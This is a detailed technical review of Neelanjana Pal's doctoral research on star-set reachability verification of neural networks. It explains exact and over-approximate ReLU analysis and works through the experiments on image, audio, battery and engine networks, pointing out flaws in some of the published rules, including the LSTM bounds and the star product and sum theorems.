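# What Neelanjana Pal's verification research shows formal guarantees can and cannot provide

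## Pal's work and how star sets prove a property of a network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, such as every reading a battery sensor could return while its error stays under one per cent, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Much of the interest in the field comes from the discovery that changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. Engineers who want to put a network in a vehicle or a medical device therefore need to know whether such changes exist near the inputs it will receive, and a search that finds none does not prove that there are none.

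Neelanjana Pal worked on this problem as a doctoral student at Vanderbilt University. According to a staff page from the Institute for Software Integrated Systems, *Neelanjana Pal*, Pal earned a degree in electrical engineering from Jadavpur University in 2015, spent two years as a project engineer at Rockwell Automation India, and in 2019 joined the laboratory of Taylor Johnson, who supervised the doctorate. Pal's dissertation, *Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), brings the results together and lists six papers, four of which Pal led. *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool* (2022) covers autoencoders, which compress a signal and rebuild it, and *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) covers networks that classify sound. The other two cover battery and jet-engine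 data and networks that label every pixel of an image. By June 2024 Pal was working at MathWorks, which makes Matlab, according to Johnson's slides, *Neural Network Verification for Robustness of Malware Classifiers* (2024). Johnson's curriculum vitae, updated in October 2025, lists no journal or main conference paper with Pal from 2024 or 2025, so the dissertation remains the fullest account of the work.

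All of these studies use the Neural Network Verification tool, or NNV, which Johnson's laboratory writes in Matlab. Pal and Johnson entered it as a team in the field's annual contest, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), and Pal later extended it to inputs of varying length and several more kinds of layer. The tool is still in use, and its entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) combines the methods explained below with a newer statistical one, which handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Pal's proofs use the older, non-statistical methods.

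### Layers, perturbations and reachable sets

A neural network is a chain of functions, called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A fully connected layer, the simplest kind, multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a fixed vector b, giving Wx + b, an affine map of x. It then applies an activation function to each number separately. A very common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Activation functions make the network hard to verify, but without them the whole chain would collapse into a single affine map and could learn very little.

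A perturbation is a change to an input, such as sensor noise or a darkened pixel, whose size somebody has bounded in advance. Pal measures that size by the L-infinity norm, the largest change made to any single input value:

‖x − x′‖∞ = max over i of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

This measure allows every input value to change at once. With a hundred sensor readings and a bound of 0.1, each reading may rise or fall by up to 0.1, independently of the others. The permitted inputs fill a box around the original input. In a hundred dimensions, that box has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, too many to test, and the worst output may not occur at a corner.

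Reachability analysis handles the whole box at once. It computes the reachable set, which contains every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs, one layer at a time, using each layer's output set as the next layer's input set. It then checks whether the reachable set overlaps the set of forbidden outputs. If it doesn't, no input in the box can cause a violation. In practice, the computer needs a way to represent an infinite set of points so that it can pass the set through each layer efficiently.

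### Star sets and affine layers

Star sets serve that purpose. A star set is a set of points written as a centre plus weighted basis vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. In symbols it is a triple ⟨c, V, P⟩, where c is the centre, V holds the basis vectors v₁ to vₘ, and P is the list of constraints (the "predicate"). It stands for the set

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, for all weights α that satisfy P }

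where P has the form Cα ≤ d, a finite number of linear inequalities.

*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) gives a small example. The input is a table of four sensor features at four time steps, and a disturbance between −2 and 2 affects only the first feature at the second step. The star's centre is the measured table. It needs only one basis vector, which has a 1 at the disturbed entry and 0 elsewhere, and the vector's coefficient α is constrained by −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. If all sixteen entries could vary, the star would need sixteen basis vectors and a pair of inequalities for each.

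An affine layer turns one star into another exactly, and the reason takes one line of algebra:

W(c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ) + b = (Wc + b) + α₁(Wv₁) + … + αₘ(Wvₘ)

The new centre is Wc + b, the new basis vectors are Wv₁ to Wvₘ, and the constraints on α are unchanged. Each point in the old star maps to a point in the new star with the same α. Conversely, each point in the new star has a permitted α, which also gives a point in the old star that maps to it. The new star therefore contains exactly the layer's outputs for inputs in the old star, even when W maps them to fewer dimensions. Pal and colleagues state this as a lemma for fully connected layers. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) prove the same for convolution, average pooling and batch normalisation, all of which are affine once training has ended. An ImageStar is a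 star whose centre and basis vectors are images.

NNV's earlier methods used polyhedra, which describe a set by inequalities on the points themselves. Polyhedra can express the same shapes as star sets, but the computer has to rework the inequalities for each affine map, which is slow. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that the exact star method ran over 70 times faster than the polyhedron method on a standard set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

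### Two treatments of ReLU

ReLU is affine on either side of zero but bends at zero. The analysis therefore computes, one neuron at a time, the lowest and highest values, l and u, that the neuron's input z can take over the star. If l is at least zero, ReLU leaves the input unchanged. If u is at most zero, the output is always zero, so the analysis sets that coordinate to zero in the centre and in every basis vector. In both cases the result is exact and remains a single star. The difficult case is when l is negative and u is positive.

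Exact analysis computes the reachable set with nothing added or missing. When a neuron's input z can change sign within a star, the analysis splits the star in two. The part where z ≥ 0 passes through unchanged, and in the part where z ≤ 0, the neuron's coordinate becomes zero. Because z is an affine function of the weights α, each split adds only one linear inequality to each part's predicate, so both parts are still stars. Each such neuron may double the number of stars, so thirty of them could produce more than a billion in the worst case. Many combinations of constraints are contradictory and drop out, but enough may remain to make the analysis impractical.

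Over-approximate analysis computes a larger set that contains the whole reachable set, at lower cost. It keeps one star. For each neuron that can change sign it adds one new variable a, standing for the neuron's output, and three inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) when plotted against z. The bent graph of ReLU forms two of its sides, so the triangle contains every true pair of input and output, and the analysis misses no real output. The rest of the triangle contains pairs that ReLU never produces. A thousand sign-changing neurons add a thousand variables and three thousand inequalities, whereas exact analysis might produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ stars.

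Even with only one star, finding l and u precisely requires solving linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints, and a large image network needs a great many of them. Tran and colleagues estimate that a single pooling layer would take about ten hours for a set of 224 × 224 images with 32 channels, at a hundredth of a second per linear program. NNV therefore first estimates the ranges roughly from the limits on α, then solves linear programs only for the cases that the estimate does not settle.

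### A worked example

A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to show the difference:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x anywhere from −1 to 1

The input star has centre 0, basis vector 1 and the constraint −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The first affine layer copies x to both neurons and subtracts 0.5 at the second. This gives a two-dimensional star with centre (0, −0.5), basis vector (1, 1) and the same constraint. The first neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1 and the second's from −1.5 to 0.5, so both can be negative or positive.

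Exact analysis cuts at x = 0 for the first neuron and at x = 0.5 for the second, which leaves three linear pieces:

- For x from −1 to 0, both neurons return zero and y = 0.
- For x from 0 to 0.5, only the first neuron is active and y = x.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, both are active and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The two cuts make three pieces rather than four because x cannot be both below 0 and above 0.5. Together, the pieces give the exact range of y, 0 to 0.5.

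Over-approximate analysis writes a₁ and a₂ for the two neurons' outputs and applies the triangle inequalities:

a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ x, a₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2

a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ x − 0.5, a₂ ≤ (x + 1)/4

The output is y = a₁ − a₂. The largest y the inequalities allow is 0.75, at x = 0.5, where a₁ can reach 0.75 while a₂ is 0. The smallest is −0.25, at x = 0, where a₁ can be 0 while a₂ reaches 0.25. The computed range is therefore −0.25 to 0.75, twice as wide as the true one. Neither endpoint can occur in the real network, where the first neuron returns 0.5 at x = 0.5, not 0.75, and the second returns 0 at x = 0, not 0.25.

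*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) describes the triangle as the minimum convex bound on ReLU, and therefore the least conservative linear relaxation. This is correct for a single neuron considered alone. The slack in the example comes from giving each neuron its own triangle, although both neurons depend on the same x. The smallest convex set containing all the true triples (x, a₁, a₂) would give the exact range, 0 to 0.5.

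Cruder methods lose more precision. After the ReLUs, interval arithmetic drops the dependence on x and keeps only the ranges of a₁ (0 to 1) and a₂ (0 to 0.5), so its range for y is −0.5 to 1. A zonotope is a star whose weights each vary independently from −1 to 1. It cannot represent a triangle, so the usual substitute is a parallelogram around the ReLU graph, which gives y a range of −0.5 to 0.875.

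### Sound, complete and the three verdicts

An analysis is sound if its computed set contains every output that can occur, and complete if the set contains only outputs that can occur. Exact analysis is both. The triangle method is sound but not complete, because its set contains 0.75, which no input produces. Pal's definition of "complete" also requires soundness, so it means the same as "exact".

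Three requirements on the example network bring out the consequences.

| Requirement | Exact analysis (0 to 0.5) | Over-approximate analysis (−0.25 to 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| y is at most 0.8 | safe | safe |
| y is at most 0.6 | safe | unknown |
| y is at most 0.4 | unsafe | unknown |

For the limit of 0.8, both methods deliver a certificate, a proved statement that a property holds for every input in a specified set. The looser method's certificate is as much a proof as the other, because the true set lies inside the larger set it computes, and that larger set stays below 0.8. Looser methods can fail to prove some true properties, but their certificates remain valid. Intervals and zonotopes could not have proved this limit either, because their upper ends, 1 and 0.875, are above it.

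The over-approximate analysis gives the same answer for the limits 0.6 and 0.4, although the network meets the first and breaks the second. In both cases the computed set extends into the forbidden region, and the set doesn't show which of its points are outputs the network can produce. Exact analysis distinguishes the two cases and also returns all the inputs that break the 0.4 limit, which are the part of the second piece with x above 0.4 and the whole of the third.

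NNV follows this logic but adds a separate component called the falsifier. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *NNV* that the exact solver returns "safe" or "unsafe", and in the unsafe case supplies the set of counterexamples. The over-approximate solver returns "safe" or "uncertain". If the result is "uncertain", the falsifier runs the network on sample inputs. The verdict becomes "unsafe" if one of them breaks the requirement and "unknown" otherwise. With the limit of 0.4, the falsifier would find a violation almost at once, since three tenths of the input range violates the limit. With the limit of 0.6, it would never find one. Sampling can also miss violations that do exist. In one of the paper's case studies, the falsifier draws 1,000 random inputs, and a violation that occupies a millionth of the input set would escape that many draws 99.9 per cent of the time.

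Pal's dissertation gives a simpler decision rule, under which a network is safe if its reachable set contains no forbidden outputs and unsafe otherwise. This is correct for the exact reachable set. With an over-approximate set, the rule would label the example network unsafe under the limit of 0.6, even though the network's output stays within that limit for every x. If the set computed by the triangle method contains forbidden outputs, the result therefore has to be "unknown" rather than "unsafe".

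The aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks, shows how often this matters on real networks. For one safety property, Tran and colleagues used exact analysis to find that 42 networks are safe and 3 are not, which took 1,371 seconds. The triangle method took 52 seconds and proved 29 safe. (The key to their results table swaps the labels for safe and unsafe, but the text gives the 29 as proofs of safety.) It therefore left 16 networks undecided, 13 of them safe and 3 unsafe. The zonotope method took 3 seconds and proved 2 safe. Exact analysis is feasible on these small networks with few inputs, though it took about 26 times as long as the triangle method. On large image networks, it can produce too many stars to be feasible.

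Newer methods combine exact and relaxed analysis. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) ranks the ReLUs by the area of their triangles, treats the largest exactly and relaxes the rest. In the worked example, the first neuron's triangle has an area of 0.5 and the second's has an area of 0.375. Cutting the star at the first neuron and keeping a triangle for the second lowers the upper bound on y from 0.75 to 0.5. This proves that y stays within the limit of 0.6, using two stars instead of three.

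## What exact and over-approximate results prove in Pal's experiments

In chapter 7 of the dissertation, Pal ran both exact and over-approximate analysis on two image classifiers to check whether each one keeps its label for an image when somebody attacks that image. The classifiers were VGG16, a 16-layer network that labels photographs from the ImageNet collection, and a smaller convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes.

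Pal chose ten attacks from Foolbox, a Python library that searches for small image changes that fool a network. Six use the gradient of the network's loss, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error. The single-pixel attack uses only the scores that the network gives each class, and the boundary, pointwise and Gaussian blur attacks use only the final label.

### A sliver of a line

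The sets that Pal verified are much smaller than the boxes described earlier. Each consists of the images

original + (l + δ) × (attacked − original), with 0 ≤ δ ≤ δmax

where l is the share of the attack applied, from 0 to 100 per cent, and δmax is 0.0000001 in one experiment and 0.0000002 in the other. As a star, the set has one basis vector, the difference between the two images, and one coefficient. It is a sliver of the straight line from the original image to its attacked version. If an attack turned a black pixel white, a change of 255 grey levels, that pixel would vary by less than 0.00003 of a level within the narrower sliver. An L-infinity box around a 224 × 224 colour image would need 150,528 basis vectors, one for each pixel value, and each value could move independently. A certificate for the sliver covers none of the images off the line.

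For VGG16, Pal attacked one photograph of a bell pepper. The tables list the verdicts as 1, 0 and 2, which NNV's online documentation defines as safe, unsafe and unknown.

| Attack | Share of attack, l | Exact | Over-approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | up to 98% | robust | robust |
| Basic iterative | up to 99% | robust | robust |
| DeepFool | up to 99% | robust | robust |
| Carlini–Wagner | below 97% | robust | robust |
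| Jacobian saliency map | 100% | robust | robust |
| L-BFGS | 0% (narrow), above 0% (wide) | not robust | unknown |
| Pointwise | above 0% | not robust | unknown |
| Gaussian blur | none | out of memory | out of memory |
| Single pixel, boundary | none | no attack generated | no attack generated |

Both methods certified the network against the same five attacks. This agreement is weak evidence about how they compare in general, because the triangle method loses precision only at neurons whose input changes sign within the set, and there may be few or no such neurons when the set is this thin. On the aircraft networks, which had larger input sets, the triangle method left 13 safe cases undecided.

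For L-BFGS and the pointwise attack, exact analysis proved a violation and over-approximate analysis was inconclusive, which is the expected difference between the two methods. Running VGG16 on one image from the narrow input set would probably have been enough to decide, since the images in the set are almost identical.

The ranges printed for these two attacks are hard to take literally. A network's scores change continuously with the image, so if VGG16 labels the bell pepper correctly with any margin, it must still do so when a small enough share of the attack is applied. "Above 0%" can therefore describe only the shares tested. The L-BFGS entry of 0% is odder still, because its narrow range starts at the original photograph, which the "up to 98%" entry for the fast gradient attack counts as correctly classified.

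The Gaussian blur experiment ran out of memory on a computer with 8 GB. The first layer of VGG16 outputs 224 × 224 × 64 numbers, about 3.2 million, and each basis vector of a star at that layer has as many. Stored in full at double precision, one basis vector takes about 26 MB. The triangle method adds a basis vector for each neuron that can change sign, so roughly 300 such neurons would fill the 8 GB.

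### Robust at one hundred per cent

The CIFAR-10 network did better. Both methods certified 100 per cent of cases against eight attacks and up to about 80 per cent against Gaussian blur. The results were the same at both widths.

A verdict of "robust" at 100 per cent needs care, because at that share the sliver begins at the attacked image itself. If the attack had succeeded, the network would mislabel that image, and no sound method could certify a set containing it. Either the eight attacks failed, or the Python network that Foolbox attacked and the Matlab network that NNV analysed treated the image differently, perhaps because of rounding or scaling. The boundary attack makes the second explanation more likely, since by Pal's description it starts from an image that already fools the network and moves only among such images. The same doubt applies to the saliency-map result for VGG16.

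The single-pixel attack gave the most informative result. The CIFAR-10 network was not robust for shares between 30 and 80 per cent, was robust again from 80 to 98 per cent, and failed above that. Pal calls this counterintuitive and suggests several causes, including the network's non-linearity. Non-linearity is enough to explain it, because a straight line through the space of images can leave the region where the network gives the right label, re-enter it and leave again. A certificate at 85 per cent therefore proves nothing about 50 per cent, even though the change at 50 per cent is smaller. Covering the whole line would take ten million certificates of width 0.0000001, or one analysis of a much wider set.

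### What an over-approximate verdict proves

Before presenting the VGG16 results, Pal writes that a network found robust by approximate analysis may not be robust. This conflicts with the dissertation's own statement that over-approximate methods are sound, because a sound method's certificate is a proof even when its bounds are loose. According to VeriVITAL's *Verification Methods*, in the NNV manual that Johnson's laboratory now publishes, a "safe" result from the over-approximate star method proves that the property holds, while an "unknown" result is inconclusive.

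When an over-approximate analysis fails to certify a network, whether the network is safe remains an open question. The rule discussed earlier from section 2.5.3 of the dissertation, under which a network is unsafe whenever its computed set meets the forbidden region, is therefore wrong. Pal gives the correct verdict for such cases, "uncertain", in section 6.2.1. The tables in chapter 7 follow section 6.2.1, marking L-BFGS and the pointwise attack as 2 rather than 0.

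An engineer who believed the mistaken remark in chapter 7 would run an exact analysis to confirm something already proved, and one who applied the incorrect rule in section 2.5.3 would reject networks that meet their requirements.

The argument for trusting a "safe" verdict assumes only that the computed set contains every output. NNV needs a separate justification of that assumption for each type of layer. The tool works layer by layer, as the code in VeriVITAL's *Architecture Overview* shows, so any outputs that one layer's rule misses never reach the later layers. The final set can then look safe because the dangerous outputs are missing from it.

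### The rule for LSTM layers

An LSTM (long short-term memory) layer reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory, called the cell state, from step to step. At each step it computes three gates, usually with values between 0 and 1, and a candidate value g for the memory. The forget gate f controls how much old memory to keep, the input gate i how much of the candidate to add, and the output gate o how much of the result to pass on:

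cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here c is the cell state, h is the output and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gates and the candidate each apply a curved activation function to an affine map of the current input and the previous output.

Tran et al. (2023) had already extended star sets to simple recurrent networks, whose steps use only affine maps, sums and activation functions, and their over-approximate method keeps its formal guarantees. An LSTM is harder to verify because it also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Pal notes that treating these products exactly would lead to quadratic constraints, which are slow to solve. In section 6.4.4, Pal instead takes a shortcut by running the LSTM on the lower bounds of the inputs and again on the upper bounds, and using the two results as the bounds of the output.

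A single LSTM unit running for one step shows that this can fail. The initial memory and output are zero, and the input x lies anywhere between −1 and 1. The input gate is sigmoid(−5x), the candidate is tanh(x + 1) and the output gate is fixed at 0.5. The forget gate doesn't matter, because there is no memory to keep. The output is

h = 0.5 × tanh( sigmoid(−5x) × tanh(x + 1) )

| x | Input gate | Candidate | Output h |
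|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.993 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.27 | 0.794 | 0.623 | 0.229 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.182 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.964 | 0.003 |

At x = −1 the gate is open but the candidate is zero, and at x = 1 the candidate is large but the gate is almost closed. Both are sizeable only between these endpoints. The shortcut evaluates only the endpoints, so it returns a range of 0 to 0.003, while the true range is 0 to about 0.229. It would therefore certify a requirement that h stay below 0.1, even though about half of all permitted inputs violate it.

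The shortcut is valid when the output rises with every input. An LSTM's output may not, since its weights can be negative and its gates can close as its candidate value grows. If a unit's output falls as x rises, the "lower bound" is above the "upper bound". With many inputs, the method amounts to testing two corners of the box, the one where every value is at its lowest and the one where every value is at its highest.

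A sound alternative takes little more computation. Over the whole input range, the gate in the example lies between 0.007 and 0.993 and the candidate between 0 and 0.964. Their product therefore lies between 0 and 0.958, which puts h between 0 and 0.372. That range is wider than the true one, but it contains every possible output.

### Products and sums of star sets

Theorem 6.4.1 of the dissertation also gives a rule for multiplying two stars directly. When both stars have the same constraints, the rule multiplies the two centres entry by entry, does the same for each pair of matching basis vectors, and keeps the constraints.

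The interval from 0 to 2 is enough to test it. As a star, it has centre 1, basis vector 1 and a weight α between −1 and 1. Multiplying it by itself under the rule gives centre 1 × 1 = 1 and basis vector 1 × 1 = 1, so the result is again the interval from 0 to 2. But 2 × 2 = 4, so the correct answer is 0 to 4. The algebra shows where the missing part went. With weights α and β for the two factors,

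(1 + α)(1 + β) = 1 + α + β + αβ

The rule multiplies centre by centre and basis vector by basis vector, but drops the two terms in which one factor's centre multiplies the other's basis vector. Here those terms are α and β, which together contribute up to 2.

Choosing a different centre and basis vectors would not fix the theorem in general, because the product of two stars need not be a star. With linear constraints, every star is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The product of two stars need not be convex, although Pal states that the product preserves convexity. A counterexample is the set of entry-by-entry products of any two points (possibly the same) on the line segment (s, 1 − s), with s from 0 to 1. This set contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint (0.5, 0.5). The midpoint would require two values of s that add up to 1 and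 multiply to 0.5, but two real numbers that add up to 1 have a product of at most 0.25.

An over-approximation can still enclose the product. For x and y between 0 and 2, the product z = xy satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ 2x + 2y − 4, z ≤ 2x and z ≤ 2y. Because these inequalities are linear, a star can represent them by adding one variable for z, much as the triangle method adds one for each ReLU. They give the correct range in the example, 0 to 4.

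*Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, published in November 2023, contains a different product rule. It also multiplies the centres, but places the two sets of basis vectors in separate blocks of a larger matrix, with zeros elsewhere. For the interval from 0 to 2, this produces a centre with one entry and basis vectors with two, so they cannot be added. The same block pattern is correct for concatenation, which joins two lists end to end, and the dissertation uses it there. Setting the basis vectors side by side without the zeros would make the dimensions match, but the result would be −1 to 3, which still excludes the possible product 4. The paper gives no endpoint rule.

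NNV's current documentation does not give a corrected rule either. VeriVITAL's *Supported Architectures & Layers* lists an LSTM layer and a star for each time step, but gives no formula for the products. The published descriptions therefore contain no sound LSTM rule. They also don't show which calculation the software performs, so the software itself may still be sound.

The dissertation's rule for adding two stars, Theorem 6.5.1, has a similar gap because it adds the matching basis vectors. The interval from −1 to 1 can be described with centre 0 and a basis vector of either 1 or −1. Adding these two descriptions under the rule gives a basis vector of 0 and a sum that is always 0, but two independent numbers from that interval can add up to anything between −2 and 2. The rule is correct when both stars share the same weights, as they can when a network adds a layer's input back to its output.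 However, the theorem allows any point of one star to combine with any point of the other, so the sum must keep both stars' basis vectors separate, each with its own weight.

### The audio classifiers

Pal's audio experiments depend on the LSTM rule. The first network distinguishes white, brown and pink noise from two features of the sound's spectrum, and classifies all its test data correctly. Pal used 100 half-second recordings of each colour. The other two networks identify which of nine men is pronouncing two Japanese vowels, although Pal's text calls the nine classes vowels. Each recording has twelve features at each of 7 to 29 time steps. A plain LSTM classified 93.51 per cent of the 370 test sequences correctly, and a network that puts convolution before the LSTM reached 96.49 per cent.

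The perturbations were large, from 50 to 90 per cent of the mean value. Pal applied them to one or all features, at one or all time steps. Percentage robustness (PR) is the share of sequences that the analysis certified as locally robust. The table gives the results when every time step could vary.

| Perturbation | Noise, both features | Vowel LSTM, one feature | Vowel LSTM, all features | Convolution + LSTM, one feature | Convolution + LSTM, all features |
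|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.33 | 68.21 | 74.86 | 49.13 | 65.89 |
| 60% | 71.67 | 60.40 | 50.29 | 40.75 | 43.64 |
| 70% | 25.67 | 50.29 | 27.17 | 34.68 | 18.78 |
| 80% | 12.33 | 43.93 | 13.01 | 30.63 | 3.17 |
| 90% | 8.33 | 39.02 | 8.38 | 26.58 | 0 |

For the noise network, 80.33 per cent corresponds to 241 of 300 sequences and 8.33 per cent to 25. Perturbing a single time step lowered the PR far less. At the 90 per cent level, the noise network still had a PR of 63.33, and the plain vowel LSTM stayed at 100 throughout.

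The two publications report the same numbers, but the 2023 paper calls the method exact star analysis, while the dissertation calls it over-approximate and leaves the exact method to future work. The dissertation's description is more plausible. Exact analysis works for ReLU because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, but an LSTM's usual activation functions are curved, so their true output sets are generally not finite collections of stars.

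The test for each sequence also loses precision. It certifies a sequence if the lowest possible score of the correct class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class. Suppose the correct class scores x + 0.1 and another class scores x, with x anywhere from 0 to 1. The correct class always scores higher, but the test fails because its lowest score, 0.1, is below the other class's highest score, 1. An uncertified sequence may therefore be robust even when the bounds on each score are exact.

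At the 50 per cent level in the table, the analysis certified more vowel sequences when all twelve features could vary than when only one could (65.89 against 49.13 per cent for the network with convolution), which is difficult to reconcile with exact analysis. Provided that the first feature moves by the same amount in both experiments, the larger perturbation includes the smaller one, so a network robust to the larger is also robust to the smaller. A sound over-approximation might lose precision unevenly enough to reverse the order, but the endpoint shortcut reverses it easily. For an output x₁ − x₂, varying x₁ alone from −1 to 1 with x₂ at zero gives endpoint results of −1 and 1. Varying both over that range gives 0 and 0, because the changes cancel at the two corners evaluated, although the true range has grown to −2 to 2.

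The running times also fit the shortcut in section 6.4.4. In Pal's star analysis of a jet-engine network, the average time at the lowest noise level rose from about 1 second to 33 seconds when the perturbation of one sensor spread from a single time step to all thirty. For the noise classifier, the reported total time fell slightly, from 0.307 to 0.263 seconds, when the perturbation spread from one value to all of them. Two runs of a network take the same time however many values vary. The networks differ, and neither observation proves which rule the software used.

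If the software did use that shortcut, it effectively tested each of the 241 noise sequences at two extreme inputs and proved nothing about the inputs between them. Some of the 241 may fail at an input in between, so 80.33 per cent would not be a lower limit on the share of robust sequences, as it would be under a sound method. It wouldn't be an upper limit either, since the score test can reject robust sequences. If the software instead used a sound rule that neither publication prints, the 241 certificates are valid. Rerunning the experiment with sound bounds on the gates and their products would show how many of the 241 sequences can still be certified.

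## Which inputs a robustness certificate covers

A robustness certificate for one input covers a small region around that input. Pal calls a network f locally robust at an input x if, for every x′,

‖x′ − x‖∞ < δ implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖∞ < ε

The number δ limits the perturbation, and ε limits the resulting change in the output. Global robustness means this property holds for every x in the network's domain.

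The verdict depends on the tolerance ε as well as on the network. In Pal's autoencoder study, the network rebuilds a sensor signal of 100 time steps, one of which contains a spike fault. The computed output bounds stayed within 0.0389 of the original signal at every step. With the same network and fault, only 95 of the 100 steps passed at a tolerance of 0.0233.

For classifiers, Pal replaces the condition on ε with a requirement that the label stay the same. No useful classifier can meet this requirement globally. The label has to change somewhere on a straight line between two inputs with different labels, so some input on that line is within δ of an input with a different label and is not locally robust. A network that outputs a number can be globally robust, because its output may change a little between nearby inputs.

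Pal's battery and engine experiments test a slightly different condition from the formula. They check whether the output for every x′ stays within a band around the true value rather than around f(x). A network can fail this test because it is sensitive to noise or because its prediction for x was already wrong.

### Noise on one battery sensor or on all of them

Pal distinguishes four types of noise, according to whether it affects one feature or all of them, and one time step or all of them. Over 30 time steps, the battery network's input has 5 features and the engine network's has 17. Depending on its type, the noise can therefore change anywhere from a single value to all 150 values in the battery network's input, or all 510 in the engine network's.

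| Noise | Varying values, battery | Varying values, engine |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, one time step | 1 | 1 |
| One feature, all time steps | 30 | 30 |
| All features, one time step | 5 | 17 |
| All features, all time steps | 150 | 510 |

At a given noise level, the last type includes the other three.

The battery network estimates how much charge is left in a lithium-ion cell. It was trained on a driving cycle recorded at 25 °C. Pal tested it on 100 consecutive inputs from data recorded at −10 °C. The allowed band was 5 per cent either side of the true charge, and the noise was a percentage of the mean. Pal used over-approximate star analysis throughout. In the table, PR is the percentage of the 100 inputs that the analysis certified, and the times are averages per input.

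| Noise level | PR, one feature | PR, all features | Time, all features at one step | Time, all features at all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 0.8 s | 36 s |
| 2.5% | 100 | 0 | 0.8 s | 59 s |
| 5% | 100 | 0 | 0.9 s | 92 s |
| 10% | 100 | 0 | 1.1 s | 164 s |

With one feature, an input took about 0.7 seconds when the noise affected one time step and 21 seconds when it affected all thirty.

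The perfect scores for one feature are partly due to Pal's choice to perturb the third feature, which appears to be temperature. In a plot of the scaled data, temperature stays between about 0.006 and 0.016, while voltage and current are mostly above 0.4. Noise of 10 per cent therefore changes temperature by about 0.001, but would change voltage by at least 0.04. The certificates for temperature do not cover an equally noisy voltage sensor.

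PR was the same whether the noise affected one time step or all thirty. Pal suggests that noise at the last step has the most influence on the output. The network's design suggests a stronger explanation. The network appears to consist of fully connected layers and activation functions, and under Pal and colleagues' formula, a fully connected layer processes each time step separately. If so, noise at the other 29 steps could not affect the charge estimate at step 30, and the 164-second analysis proved nothing more about that estimate than the 1.1-second analysis did.

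### A score of zero and a partial overlap

The analysis certified every input at 1 per cent noise and none at 2.5 per cent, so the score fell from 100 to 0 per cent. At the higher noise level, each computed range extended beyond the allowed band. Because these ranges are over-approximations, each verdict is "unknown" rather than "unsafe". Even if every input set does contain a violation, most of the inputs in each set may be harmless.

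The results at 1 per cent prove that some inputs in the 2.5 per cent boxes are safe. Each 1 per cent box lies inside the 2.5 per cent box around the same input, and Pal certified all 100 of the smaller boxes. When five values vary, the smaller box fills 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, of the larger one, and the rest of the larger box remains undecided. Pal could then have looked for violations by running the network on the 32 corners of each five-value box, which takes little computation.

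Pal also reports percentage overlap robustness (POR), which gives partial credit. It is the fraction of the computed range that lies inside the allowed band, averaged over all inputs. With noise on all features, POR was 73.87 per cent at the 2.5 per cent noise level, 35.95 per cent at 5 per cent and 17.89 per cent at 10 per cent.

An overlap of 74 per cent leaves part of the computed range outside the band, so it does not prove that every output is safe. It also does not mean that an output has a 74 per cent chance of being safe, because the calculation assigns no probabilities to the inputs and the outputs may not be spread evenly over the range. The small network from the first section shows how misleading the score can be. For y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x from −1 to 1, the triangle method computes a range of −0.25 to 0.75.

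- If the allowed band is 0 to 0.5, the overlap is 50 per cent, yet every real output is inside the band.
- If the allowed band is 0.01 to 0.75, the overlap is 74 per cent, yet y is below 0.01 for just over half of the permitted inputs.

POR is still useful for diagnosis. In the battery study it roughly halves each time the noise doubles, as it would if the band lay inside the computed range and the range widened in proportion to the noise. If so, the range at 2.5 per cent noise is about 1.35 times as wide as the band. A nearly affine network would produce this pattern, and the triangle method overestimates the range of such a network only slightly, so at least some of the violations at 2.5 per cent are probably real.

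Pal and colleagues illustrate both scores with an example of five time steps. They describe two of the steps as robust but count three when calculating PR, so they get 60 per cent instead of the correct 40 per cent.

### One hundred inputs and the whole domain

A PR of 100 per cent consists of 100 local certificates and does not establish global robustness, though Pal and colleagues describe PR and POR as measures of global robustness and label them that way in their tables. Global robustness is a claim about every input in the domain, so a single failure between the tested inputs would refute it.

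The tested inputs cover very little of the domain. Suppose each of the five features runs from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5. A box that allows 1 per cent noise is then 0.01 wide along each feature, and covering all possible readings at a single time step would take 100⁵, or ten billion, boxes. The 100 inputs are also close together. They are consecutive, so neighbouring inputs probably share 29 of their 30 time steps, and Pal's plot of the results runs only from 62 to 80 per cent charge.

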